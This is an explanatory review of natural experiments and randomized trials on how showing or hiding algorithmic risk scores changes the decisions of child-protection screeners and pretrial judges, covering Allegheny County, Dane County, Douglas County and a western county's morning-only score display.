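# Showing and withholding algorithmic risk scores: what natural experiments reveal about human decisions

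## What can be learned from showing a score to some decision-makers and hiding it from others?

An algorithmic risk score is a number, computed from records, that ranks a case by its predicted chance of a bad outcome. Many courts in the United States use such scores to help decide whom to release before trial, and some child protection agencies use them to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In both places, an official receives the score and then makes the decision. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, observe that humans still make the final decision in many settings, especially where the stakes are high. Institutions that work this way rely on the official to notice when the score is wrong or irrelevant. How well the official can do this depends on how strongly the score influences the decision.

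Records of past scores and decisions cannot show whether a score influenced an official, because an official who agrees with a score may have followed it or may have reached the same view from the case papers. To tell these apart, researchers look for similar cases in which the official did not see the score, got it too late, or saw a wrong one. Most such comparisons are natural experiments, in which a software fault, a timetable or an administrative rule determined who saw what. Researchers have arranged randomized trials in a few places.

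### Screening reports of child maltreatment

A child protection case in the United States usually begins with a call to a hotline, often from a teacher, doctor or police officer who is legally required to report suspicions. Agencies received about 4.365 million of these reports, known as referrals, in the 2024 fiscal year and screened in 47.1 percent of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the annual federal statistics. Agencies screen in a referral by sending it for investigation or a milder assessment, and screen it out by closing it without either, typically because the caller alleged nothing that counts as abuse or neglect, gave too little information, or should have called another agency.

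Practice varies by county. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a large county in the western United States where a hotline worker writes up each call and a hotline supervisor sorts it. Emergencies go straight to a caseworker or the police, and most other genuine allegations go to a screening team of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers. The team has an hour to review up to four referrals. It reads the caller's account, the family's earlier referrals and any criminal or court history, and its supervisor can open a dashboard that shows the score.

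The best-known tool of this kind is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh has used since August 2016. The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) describes it as the first in child welfare in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains how the early version worked. Two statistical models estimated, for every child named in a call, the chance of removal from home and the chance of another referral. The call worker saw one number from 1 to 20, the highest score that any child received from either model. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the referral carried a mandatory flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), investigators and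 later caseworkers never see the score.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills 2026) reports that for a similar tool in a Colorado county, a score of 1 corresponded to a predicted chance of removal within two years below 0.5 percent, a score of 15 to 14 percent, and a score of 20 to 48 percent. Most of the tool's predictive power came from the family's past contact with the agency, and the new allegation was not an input. So workers are right to depart from the score when a child with a long history scores high but the caller describes nothing that the law treats as maltreatment, or when a child with no history scores low but the caller describes sexual abuse, which the agency must investigate.

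### Releasing people before trial

After an arrest, a judge holds a short first appearance hearing to decide whether the person goes free while the charges are pending, and on what conditions. The judge mainly considers the risks that the person will miss later court dates or commit a new crime in the meantime.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recurs in this research. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the project that supports courts in using it, lists nine factors: age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, and several on past convictions, missed court dates and incarceration. Weighted points from these factors produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. Each jurisdiction writes its own table that turns the scores into recommended release conditions. A judge may react differently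 to this recommendation than to the scores alone.

Researchers ran the first randomized trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. Clerks calculated the scores from online records and gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history behind them. According to Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident in every case, and in some cases the defense lawyer's information about the person's job, family and time in the area, or further details from the prosecutor. The judge mainly chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return that costs nothing, and cash bail.

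### Agreement and influence

Judges and screeners would often agree with a score they had never seen. In the notation of *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), *X* stands for the recorded facts of a case, such as age and prior record, *U* for relevant facts that only the official sees, such as an expression of remorse, and *ε* for irrelevant cues and fatigue. The machine's prediction is *f*(*X*), and the official's is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*). Both depend on *X*, so they tend to rise and fall together even when the official has not seen the score.

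Grimon and Mills note that child protection workers in the Colorado county could look up nearly everything the algorithm used. The information available to the human and the algorithm also overlapped in Dane County, where Imai and colleagues found that higher scores went with harsher decisions even when the judge had received no printout.

Agencies and reviewers nevertheless tend to report agreement rates. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) puts the "concurrence rate" for flagged referrals at 61 percent over the first two years. That figure is consistent with the flag having almost no effect, if staff would have screened in 60 percent of those referrals anyway, or a large effect, if they would have screened in 40 percent.

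A hypothetical example shows what the missing comparison adds. The same workers decide 100 referrals, 50 with high scores and 50 with low ones, once with the scores hidden and once with the scores shown. A decision agrees with the score when a worker screens in a high-score referral or screens out a low-score one.

| | Scores hidden | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| High-score cases screened in, of 50 | 35 | 38 |
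| Low-score cases screened in, of 50 | 20 | 18 |
| Decisions that agree with the score, of 100 | 65 | 70 |
| Score gradient | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Workers agreed with the score in 70 percent of cases when they could see it. They also agreed with it in 65 percent of cases when it was hidden and they could not have been following it. The net change is five decisions in a hundred, with three more high-score cases screened in and two fewer low-score ones.

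The total number of cases screened in barely reflects the change, rising only from 55 to 56. This also happens in practice. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) found that forecasts had no apparent effect on the share of inmates the Pennsylvania parole board released, though the mix of inmates released seemed to change.

A better summary is the score gradient, which is how steeply the screen-in rate rises with the score. The gradient is 0.30 with scores hidden (35/50 minus 20/50) and 0.40 with scores shown (38/50 minus 18/50). When the high-score and low-score groups are the same size, the agreement rate equals one half plus half the gradient, so the 0.10 difference reflects the same five decisions on a different scale. The gradient is more useful for real scores that run from 1 to 20, because an analyst can fit a slope across all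 of them without first deciding where "high" begins.

Five is also only the minimum number of decisions the display altered. It may have led workers to screen in three more high-score families and left the other 47 decisions unchanged. Or it may have led them to screen in eight more and screen out five others, because workers who saw a high score reread the file and found that the old trouble was over. The table would look the same in both cases, although 13 of these 50 decisions would have changed in the second case and only three in the first.

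The totals limit how many decisions could have changed. A changed decision must disagree with the score in one condition and agree with it in the other. There are 35 disagreements with scores hidden and 30 with scores shown, so between 5 and 65 decisions changed. To conclude that exactly five changed, one must assume that showing a score never turns agreement into disagreement. Nobody can check this assumption case by case, because no one decides the same case both with and without the score.

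Dane County provides a real example. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who judge the overall effect of such tools to be modest, write that judges who received the PSA's recommendation "follow" it 70 percent of the time. In the trial's interim data, which Ben-Michael and colleagues published, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9 percent of the cases where the judge had not received it and in 75.5 percent of those where the judge had. The difference of 5.6 points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Each group had almost 950 cases. With 100 in each, as in the invented example, the standard error would be over six points, and chance could easily produce a difference of five.

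A low agreement rate is poor evidence that officials ignore the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners may trust a tool's estimate of risk and still not follow it, because the allegation itself, a recent investigation or a shortage of staff matters more in that case.

### How a score comes to be hidden, and what each comparison assumes

All of these comparisons need a score even for cases in which the official didn't see one. Dane County's clerks calculated the PSA for every arrest and withheld half the printouts. In the western county, Haim and Vaithianathan had the model's prediction for every referral, whether or not the team could see it. Without these hidden scores, an analyst could compare overall rates but could not measure how those rates changed with the score in the group that decided without it.

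The simplest source of variation is the *first rollout*, which lets researchers compare decisions made before and after an agency switched the tool on. This comparison assumes that nothing else affecting decisions changed at the same time, which is a strong assumption in child protection. Child Welfare Monitor calculates that the share of referrals that agencies screened in fell every year after 2015, from 57.6 percent in 2017 to 47.1 percent in 2024, and links the fall to centralized intake, new screening procedures and a political climate less friendly to intervention. A typical county that installed a score halfway through that period would have recorded a decline regardless of the score's effect. This problem affects the gradient somewhat less than the overall rate, but the gradient can still shift because a county that tightens its standards may drop its low-risk cases first.

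A comparison group helps. In the western county a *technical gap* meant that the case management system could display scores in morning screening sessions and not in afternoon ones. This permits a difference-in-differences estimate, which takes the change over time in the group that gained the score and subtracts the change in the group that did not. Suppose morning teams went from screening in 46 percent of referrals to 43 percent, while afternoon teams went from 42 to 41. The morning fell by three points and the afternoon by one, so the estimate is a fall of two points. In the regression form that researchers use,

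*Y* = β₀ + β₁·Morning + β₂·After + β₃·(Morning × After),

β₁ is the standing gap between the sessions (4 points), β₂ is the drift that both share (−1), and β₃ is the effect of interest (−2). Mornings and afternoons need not be alike for this to work. They need parallel trends: without the tool, the gap between them would have stayed the same. The analyst must also know which session handled each of the earlier cases.

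A *late score* is a forecast that staff finish too late for the hearing. Some forecasts for Pennsylvania's parole board were late in 2012, and Berk treats the delays as close to random, assuming that they had nothing to do with the inmate. Recorded data can partly test this assumption, because if the delays were random, inmates with and without forecasts should be similar on average in every recorded characteristic. They mostly were, but 54 percent of inmates with forecasts were flagged for violent offenses, compared with 34 percent of those without, because staff had prioritized violent cases. Berk could address this difference by analyzing flagged and unflagged inmates separately, but that method can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

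With a *wrong score*, the official sees a faulty number. During Allegheny County's rollout, a fault in the data feed made the shown score differ in some cases from the assessed score, the one the model should have produced. Analysts can compare referrals with the same assessed score but different shown scores. These comparisons help test for anchoring, which means giving a displayed number more weight than its information deserves, because the fault changed the number without changing the family's true record. They assume that the error was unrelated to anything else workers could see and act on. That assumption is somewhat doubtful because the fault often replaced counts and indicators with zeros, and a false zero can only occur in a family that has something on record.

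A *cutoff* provides a narrower comparison. In the western county, a score of 14 appeared in yellow as medium risk, and a score of 15 appeared in orange as high risk. Referrals with these two scores have nearly the same predicted risk but different labels, so if the screen-in rate jumps between them, the label presumably caused the jump. This method is called regression discontinuity, and it requires that nothing else changes at the cutoff and that nobody can nudge a case across it. The result applies only to cases near the cutoff. Because officials see a score on both sides, the method measures the effect of a label or recommendation but not the effect of having a score at all.

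The last design is *random assignment*. The Dane County judge received a printout when the case number ended in an even digit, and a clerk issued the numbers in sequence before prosecutors could know them. In Colorado, a computer randomly assigned whole households, and a family kept its status if someone reported it again. Randomization addresses the differences between groups, recorded and unrecorded, that trouble the other designs, but it doesn't prevent interference, where a score shown in one case affects the decision in another. A judge who has read several hundred printouts may learn which records earn a 6 and apply that knowledge to cases without a printout. The hidden-score group would then be partly exposed, and the measured effect would be too small. Imai and colleagues state that they assume no interference, and they use only each person's first case in the study. This restriction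 removes interference between one person's cases more reliably than it removes the effect of the judge's learning.

Workers don't always look at a score when it is available. The Colorado teams wrote the score into their notes in at least 73 percent of the discussions where they could have opened it. Comparing those discussions with the rest could be misleading, because workers chose when to look and may have looked most when they were unsure. Researchers therefore usually report an intention-to-treat effect, which compares all cases where the score was available with all cases where it was not, whether or not anyone opened it. This is the relevant effect for an agency deciding whether to install a voluntary tool, but it understates how much seeing the score changes decisions. In the invented example, availability changed five decisions per hundred cases. If teams opened the score 73 percent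 of the time, and availability made no difference when they left it closed, the net effect was about seven decisions per hundred cases in which somebody looked. Workers sometimes look without making a note, so the true share would be higher than 73 percent and the effect closer to five.

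## What happened when one county could show scores only in the morning?

On December 16, 2021, a large western county began using risk scores that its system could display in the morning but not in the afternoon. Haim and Vaithianathan used this gap to estimate how the score changed decisions. They report modest effects: with access to the score, staff screened in fewer low-risk referrals and moved some families to a milder kind of investigation, and the score mattered less over time. Their tables support only part of this account, and the county's records lack the session labels needed for a full difference-in-differences comparison.

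### The session, the screen and the model

Several teams meet each morning and several more each afternoon. Screening is a side duty that staff sign up for a few times a month, so the teams' members keep changing. A team that screens in a referral also assigns it to one of two tracks. The formal track, High Risk Assessment, must end in a finding. If the caseworker confirms the allegation, the case usually goes on a state registry, which can bar the person responsible from certain jobs. The informal track, Family Assessment Response, requires no finding and intrudes less on the family.

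The supervisor's dashboard showed the score with a color from green to red and one of five risk categories from very low to very high. The county told supervisors to treat the score as one more piece of information and to run the meeting as before. The model is a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which drops weak predictors by setting their weights to zero. It uses 460 recorded features to estimate the chance that a child will be removed from home within 24 months. The model ranks a child whom the agency later removed above one whom it did not about 76 percent of the time.

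Haim and Vaithianathan do not explain why the system could display scores only in the morning. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019), the methodology report for a similar tool in Colorado, describes a likely reason. In Douglas County, the state's computer system matched new referrals to family records overnight, so no score existed until the day after the call. The two models are at least closely related, since both descriptions give 460 predictors and 221,519 training records, though they date the records differently. If the western county had the same overnight matching, morning teams reviewed the previous day's calls, which had scores, and afternoon teams reviewed that morning's calls, which did not. Whether a team saw a score would then have depended on the hour of the call, and callers and their concerns vary by hour.

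### What the data cover

The full dataset covers 37,079 referrals from October 2020 to September 2023. It contains 129,479 observations, one for each child on each referral. A referral names three or four children on average, so a single team decision appears several times. Haim and Vaithianathan could link only about 22,800 observations to the supervisor who led the session, and they estimated the tool's effect on screening from that subset or a smaller one. The abstract's figure of 130,000 observations therefore overstates the evidence behind those estimates.

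The stated model is the difference-in-differences regression set out earlier, adjusted for the child's race, the type of allegation, the type of caller and whether the family already had an open case. It includes a separate intercept for each supervisor, because some screen in more readily than others, and one for each calendar day, to account for countywide changes. The researchers also let the effect differ across the five risk categories.

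### Effects by risk level and track

The paper compares cases by whether the tool was available (the intention-to-treat comparison) and by whether the team consulted the score. The table gives both comparisons in percentage points, from the regressions with the most adjustments. Each entry is the sum of the coefficient for that category and the coefficient for very-low-risk cases.

| Risk category | Available: screened in | Available: formal track | Available: informal track | Consulted: screened in | Consulted: formal track | Consulted: informal track |
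|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 | +1.2 | −4.9 | −1.8 | +6.2 | −8.0 |
| Low | −4.0 | +2.5 | −6.5 | −9.1 | −1.4 | −7.7 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −0.6 | −1.9 | −8.6 | +5.6 | −14.2 |
| High | +4.8 | +7.1 | −2.6 | −4.2 | +5.7 | −9.9 |
| Very high | +1.6 | +3.0 | −1.6 | −1.7 | +0.6 | −2.2 |

Before any adjustment, teams screened in 43.7 percent of cases when the tool was available and 47.3 percent when it was not, a difference of 3.6 points with a standard error of 1.1. With the tool, the rate fell slightly in the three lower risk categories and rose for high-risk cases. The fall of 3.7 points for very-low-risk cases has a standard error of 2.3, so it could easily be chance. The gap between the changes for high-risk and very-low-risk cases is less likely to be chance, at 8.5 points with a standard error of 3.2.

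This conflicts with the abstract, which says the effects did not extend to higher-risk referrals. If anything, having the score available made the score gradient less perverse, mostly by raising the rate for high-risk cases. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, a randomized trial in Northampton County, also found that access to a score changed decisions mainly for the children at highest predicted risk.

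The relationship between risk and screening decisions needed correcting because teams in this county screened in very-high-risk referrals least often. Without the tool, they screened in about 46 percent of very-low-risk cases and 34 percent of very-high-risk ones. With it, the figures were 40 and 35 percent. Even when a supervisor could display a red "very high" label, teams closed nearly two-thirds of those referrals. This may be partly because many high-scoring families already had an open case, and a team can leave the new concern to the caseworker in charge. Adjusting for open cases, allegations and callers roughly halves the shortfall for the very-high-risk group.

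The abstract's claim about low-risk referrals matches the comparison by use, where the screen-in rate was about nine points lower for low-risk and medium-risk cases when the team had consulted the score. The body of the paper is inconsistent. It first attributes the overall change to more screening in of very-low-risk and low-risk referrals, then reports a negative effect for the low and medium categories. The caption of the relevant plot refers to screening out, which may explain the confusion. The coefficients, which the paper labels as effects on screening in, show a reduction for low-risk and medium-risk cases and almost none for very-low-risk ones.

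All ten estimates for the informal track in the table are negative, and eight of the ten for the formal track are positive, yet the paper concludes that the tool moved cases toward the informal track. That conclusion seems to rest on an exception, the simplest regression by use. There, consulting the score was associated with a fall of 16 points in formal investigations of low-risk cases and a rise of 2 points in informal ones. With all the adjustments, the fall shrinks to 1.4 points and the rise disappears.

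### Why the comparison by use is weak

As in Colorado, teams chose when to consult the score. Here even the direction of the result depends on the sample. In one table, which covers 12,243 observations after deployment, teams screened in 46 percent of cases when they used the tool and 39 percent when they did not. In the regression sample of 6,845 observations, the rate was 6.3 percentage points lower when they used it. Haim and Vaithianathan do not explain how they arrived at the smaller sample.

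The risk categories in that sample also look wrong. In the availability data, formal investigations become steadily more common as risk rises, from 9 percent of very-low-risk cases to over 22 percent of very-high-risk ones. In the sample for the comparison by use, the rates for cases where nobody consulted the score are 15, 21, 7, 18 and 6 percent, from lowest risk to highest. It seems unlikely that teams formally investigated low-risk families more than three times as often as very-high-risk ones, so somebody may have mixed up the category labels. If so, the fall for "low-risk" referrals belongs to some other group.

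The same problem of choice affects the findings on what happened to the children later. In one regression, use of the tool was associated with a repeat referral rate 3.2 percentage points lower within two years, but in a simple comparison the rate was higher with the tool, at 56 percent against 51. Removals within 75 days were more common when the team had used the score, at 0.36 percent against 0.13, but the numbers were small, roughly 16 children out of 4,424 against 10 out of 7,819. The difference in removals within two years, 2.1 percent against 1.7, could be due to chance.

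A standard remedy would be to use the scores' availability as an instrument, counting only the variation in use that the timetable produced. The paper describes this calculation but reports no results from it. Any flaws in the comparison between mornings and afternoons would also affect this calculation.

### Are mornings and afternoons comparable?

After deployment, morning teams screened in 48 percent of cases and afternoon teams 37 percent, though the average score was 11 in both groups. This gap of 11 percentage points is larger than any estimate of the effect of making the tool available, but how much of it the tool caused depends on the gap before December 2021. If the morning rate was already 11 points higher, the tool changed nothing overall. If it was 15 points higher, the tool lowered the screen-in rate by 4 points, and if it was 5 points higher, the tool raised the rate by 6.

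Nobody can say which is right, because the earlier timestamps were too unreliable to separate morning sessions from afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan write in their limitations discussion that this made a difference-in-differences estimate "impossible to implement", although their abstract names it as their method. Their printed regressions use a single indicator for whether the tool was available, instead of separate terms for morning and for the period after deployment. When these regressions include an intercept for each day, the days before deployment help estimate only the adjustments for case type, because the tool was never available on those days. The estimated effect therefore comes from comparing mornings with afternoons on the same day, and it includes any difference between the sessions that would exist without the tool.

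Another discrepancy is that the screen-in rates differ for what should be the same cases. Teams screened in 43.7 percent of cases with the tool available but 48 percent of morning cases after deployment. The regression's fit statistics also imply that it counted about 2,400 cases as having the tool available, whereas the comparison of sessions included 5,864 morning cases.

The recorded differences between the two sets of cases are too small to explain the gap in screening. Medical staff reported 18 percent of afternoon cases and 15 percent of morning ones, and parental substance abuse appeared in 21 percent of afternoon cases and 19 percent of morning ones. Even if teams screened in every case of one kind and none of the others, a difference of two or three points in how common that kind was would move the overall rate by only two or three points. The gap also lies entirely in the informal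 track, where about 34 percent of morning cases and 20 percent of afternoon ones went. Formal investigations were slightly more common in the afternoon.

One possible cause is how the county handles overruns. When a team runs out of time on a quieter day, its remaining referrals can go to an afternoon team or to the next day's session. If teams leave certain kinds of cases until last, the sessions will receive different kinds of referrals, and the recorded variables may not capture the difference. Supervisor intercepts do not correct for this, because the same supervisor would still see different cases in the two sessions.

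The 8.5-point contrast between high-risk and very-low-risk cases is the estimate least affected by these problems. A standing morning gap cancels out of this contrast if it is the same at every risk level. That is a weaker assumption than having no gap at all, but it is untested. The contrast is also still subject to the doubts about which cases the regression counted as available.

### Fading effects and colored labels

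Haim and Vaithianathan write that the effects were strongest in the early months and then subsided, but none of their tables estimates the effect month by month. An appendix figure shows that use of the tool rose over time, so if the effects did fade, it was not because teams stopped opening the dashboard. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff either absorbed the model's lessons or learned to disregard it. Disregarding it would reduce the tool's influence, whereas staff who had absorbed its lessons would apply them in afternoon sessions too, and the difference between sessions would shrink even as the tool's influence spread. The suggestion that staff absorbed the lessons is hard to reconcile with the researchers' argument elsewhere that such learning does not threaten their design because staff used the tool too rarely to extrapolate from it.

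The researchers also tested whether the colors mattered, using a regression discontinuity at each category boundary. Two of the four boundaries, including the one between yellow and orange, made no apparent difference. Teams screened in more referrals and chose the formal track more often just above the boundary between orange and red. They screened in fewer just above the boundary between very low and low risk, the opposite of the effect expected from a higher-risk label. The paper presents these results as plots without numerical estimates. Afternoon cases would be a useful check because no color appeared on those screens, so a jump at the same boundary would point to some other cause.

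Rhema Vaithianathan has a professional interest in the result. She founded and directs the Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology (AUT), which builds risk models for public agencies, according to AUT's *Using data to create social equity*. She led the work on the Douglas County tool, and Grimon and Mills credit her and her colleagues with the tool in their Colorado trial. The paper on the western county gives her affiliation but doesn't say who built the county's model. Its policy advice favors such tools, suggesting that agencies could presume high-risk referrals need investigation unless the team explains why not. However, the small and fading effects it reports do little to promote them. Her interest is a reason to rely more on the paper's coefficients than on its summary where the two disagree.

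### The after-hours gap in Douglas County

In Douglas County, a suburb of Denver with about 346,000 people, teams met in the morning to review the previous day's referrals. After the county introduced its tool in February 2019, some referrals that arrived after 5 pm also had no score, because the tool ran once a day at the close of business and did not score late arrivals retroactively. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) mention this in passing in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* but do not estimate an effect from it.

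This gap is better than the western county's in one respect, because the same team could review cases with and without scores in the same meeting. The callers would still differ, because schools make about a quarter of the county's reports and are mostly closed by evening. A study would therefore need exact arrival times to focus on calls shortly before and after five o'clock. It would also need to calculate the missing scores afterward from the records as they stood that day, and to measure how decisions normally differ between calls before and after five. The county's randomized trial could provide that measurement, because some of its teams saw no scores at all. The display could not have caused any difference in how those teams treated earlier and later calls, so the analyst could subtract that difference.

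Sample size would be a serious obstacle. Douglas County teams looked at the score only after reaching a preliminary decision, and they seldom reconsidered. In transcripts covering 207 referrals, some with scores and some without, Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. If half of the referrals had scores, that is about two changes per hundred. Detecting an effect of two percentage points with 80 percent power would take roughly 9,000 referrals on each side of the 5 pm cutoff, far more than a county of this size is likely to receive around that hour in several years. Teams also guessed aloud what the missing scores would have been, so the tool had some influence even on unscored cases. A record of each team's preliminary and final decisions would be more informative than a comparison across the cutoff, because it would show directly how often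 teams changed their decisions after seeing the score.

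## How did decisions change when Allegheny County first displayed scores?

Allegheny County introduced its screening tool for all hotline screeners at once in August 2016, so researchers have had to compare referrals from before and after that month. Staff became more likely to investigate families with the highest predicted risk of losing a child to foster care, and less likely to investigate the rest. Researchers cannot easily tell whether the displayed score, the mandatory flag, or other county changes at about the same time caused this shift.

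### How the score reached the screener

Each of the tool's two models divided children into twenty equal groups by predicted risk, so a score of 20 put a child in the riskiest 5 percent. Each referral was given the score of its highest-scoring child, which made high scores common. The flag required a removal score of at least 18. Only 15 percent of children should score that high, but about 26 percent of referrals in the main study of the rollout did.

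According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), screeners ran the tool after reviewing the allegations and the family's history in the county's linked databases. They could already consult these databases before 2016, but they had little guidance on how to weigh what they found, and the county could not tell whether they had looked. The flag made investigation the default, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged referral. Even so, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff screened in only 66 percent of the referrals that displayed a flag.

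Accounts differ on whether the screen showed a flagged referral's score as well as the flag. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the flag as an addition to the score. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), the county's first evaluation, describes a screen that displayed either the flag or the score. More recent versions do hide some scores. A referral with a score of 18 to 20 and a child under 16 appears only as "high-risk protocol", and one with a score of 12 or less and no child under 7 appears only as "low-risk protocol" (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The default is to screen in high-risk referrals and screen out low-risk ones, but supervisors regularly override both defaults. The low-risk protocol began in November 2018, so it was not part of the first rollout.

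### Which referrals did staff investigate more often?

Researchers calculated hidden scores for the earlier referrals by running the model on the county's records, reconstructed as closely as possible to their state at the time of each call. The reconstruction is slightly imperfect because staff may have corrected some details, such as a child's demographic data, after the call.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used this method in a fuller version of their 2020 paper. They compared 12,680 referrals from January 2015 to July 2016 with 10,946 from August 2016 to December 2017. They left out referrals that the county had to investigate by law and referrals about families already under investigation, since screeners had no decision to make on these. They grouped the rest by assessed score because the data fault had distorted many of the shown scores and they could not reproduce the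 fault for earlier calls.

| Referrals | Screened in before | Screened in after | Odds before | Odds after | Odds after ÷ odds before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed as flagged | 65% | 77% | 1.86 | 3.35 | 1.80 |
| All others | 61% | 49% | 1.56 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

Before the rollout, a referral that would have qualified for a flag was only 4 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than one that would not. Afterward, the gap was 28 points. The overall share of referrals screened in for investigation fell from 63 to 57 percent.

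The odds in the table are the chance of screening in divided by the chance of screening out. They rose by a factor of 1.80 for flagged referrals and fell to 0.61 of their earlier value for the others, so the flagged group's odds grew about 2.9 times relative to the rest. The study's regression estimates the same contrast while adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. It measures effects in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so that effects add instead of multiplying:

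log-odds of screening in = β₀ + β₁*S* + β₂*M* + (β₃ + β₄*S* + β₅*M*) × *D* + adjustments

Here *S* is the assessed score, *M* is 1 for a referral assessed as flagged, and *D* is 1 after the rollout. The score gradient before the rollout, β₁, is 0.064 per point, and its change after the rollout, β₄, is −0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The general shift after the rollout, β₃, is −0.620. The extra change for flagged referrals, β₅, is 1.170, so their odds grew by a factor of *e*¹·¹⁷⁰ ≈ 3.2 relative to other referrals with the same score.

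By these numbers, the log-odds of investigation fell by almost the same amount for an unflagged referral with a score of 5 (0.63) as for one with a score of 15 (0.65). If screeners had used the displayed score to sort unflagged referrals, the drop should have been larger at 5 than at 15. For a flagged referral with a score of 19, the log-odds rose by 0.51, enough to raise a 65 percent chance of investigation to about 76 percent.

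The regression therefore seems to suggest that the number itself had little effect and that most of the change came from the rule attached to the highest scores. But the estimate for the number is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.026 to 0.023, so the gradient could have become more than a third steeper or shallower. A single slope also averages over differences along the scale. When the researchers refitted the model with more weight on particular scores, they found that decisions had become more responsive to the score at the high end. The flagged term was more stable, and it remained at 1.152 when they replaced the straight line with a flexible curve.

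### Was it the flag?

A bigger problem is that *M* records whether a referral should have had a flag, not whether the screener saw one. Because of the data fault, the flag appeared on only 891 of the 2,849 referrals that qualified. Staff screened in qualifying referrals at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared, but if the approval rule had directly caused the increase, the increase should have been concentrated in those 891. In the regression, a missing flag reduces the 1.170 by only 0.22.

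Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations for the increase. High displayed scores may have caused it, because most of the referrals with missing flags still had fairly high scores, as only a tenth of all displayed scores were off by more than five points. The tool may also have led screeners to pay more attention to family history in general. The first explanation would mean that the displayed score mattered more than the regression's flat gradient implies, and the second that the rollout changed screeners' decisions even where the displayed score was too low.

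Changes in county policy are another possible cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there appeared to be no policy change around the time of deployment, and Rittenhouse and colleagues know of no related change either. But Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several changes that accompanied the tool's full implementation. Screeners, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, began making their own recommendations. The county also changed its rules on field screens, which are home visits that help staff decide whether to investigate. It stopped requiring them for families whose youngest child was between 4 and 6, and began requiring them for any family with four or more referrals in two years and no investigation.

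This last rule could have increased investigations of high-scoring families even without the tool, because a long referral history tends to raise the score. But the timing is evidence against it being the main cause. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince date full implementation to December 2016, while De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the screen-in rate for qualifying referrals jumped in August. The new rules cannot explain that jump if they took effect only in December.

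### Was the change already under way?

Fogliato and colleagues also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none should exist. They compared referrals from 2015 with referrals from the first seven months of 2016, when screeners still had no scores. Screen-in rates in the two periods were similar across the whole range of scores, so decisions had not already begun to follow predicted risk more closely. They also repeated the regression on the three months before the rollout and the three months starting in December 2016, after the county had fixed an early problem with scoring newborns. The flagged term was 1.53, and the change in the gradient was again close to zero.

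The placebo test is better evidence about the pattern of decisions than about the overall screen-in rate. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the share of children the county screened in fell by 0.45 percentage points a month between January 2015 and July 2016. At that pace, the 2016 rate in the placebo test should have been about four points below the 2015 rate. With only a few hundred referrals at each score, a difference of that size could easily go unnoticed. Some of the fall from 61 to 49 percent among unflagged referrals may therefore have happened before the tool was introduced.

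Limited staff may explain some of the remaining fall in the investigation rate for unflagged referrals, since each extra investigation of a flagged family leaves less time for others. But only about a quarter of referrals were flagged, so a fall of about four points among the others would have offset the 12-point rise among flagged referrals. The actual fall was 12 points. A general decline in investigations would affect both groups, so the widening gap between them is better evidence of the tool's influence than either group's change alone.

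The size of this shift is also similar in both versions of the study, although the levels differ. In the 2020 paper, the screen-in rate for qualifying referrals rose from 58 to 71 percent and the overall rate stayed near 45 percent. The 2022 paper has higher rates in both periods and does not explain why. Rittenhouse and colleagues report an overall rate of 44 percent for a longer period, which is closer to the 2020 paper's figure.

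### The county's first evaluation

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, whom the county hired to evaluate the tool, examined whether staff were choosing the right referrals, not whether decisions followed the score. They compared about 31,000 children referred before the rollout with 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. They omitted the first four months after the rollout because the tool initially scored a referral only if at least one child on it already had a county record, which excluded many newborns.

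The evaluation counted a decision to screen in as accurate if the county took further action after investigating, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. By this measure, accuracy rose from 42.9 to 46.6 percent, or by 2.9 points after adjusting for the kinds of families referred. It jumped by about 10 points at first and then declined by roughly half a point a month. A decision to screen out counted as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days. Accuracy for these decisions slipped from 85.0 to 84.3 percent, which could be chance. The evaluation also found no significant change in how much individual screeners differed.

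Fogliato and colleagues likewise found that a larger share of investigations led to further action. The share that led the county to accept the family for services rose from 14 to 17 percent, and the share that reopened a closed case rose from 11 to 16 percent. Investigators did not see the score, so it could not have directly influenced these later decisions.

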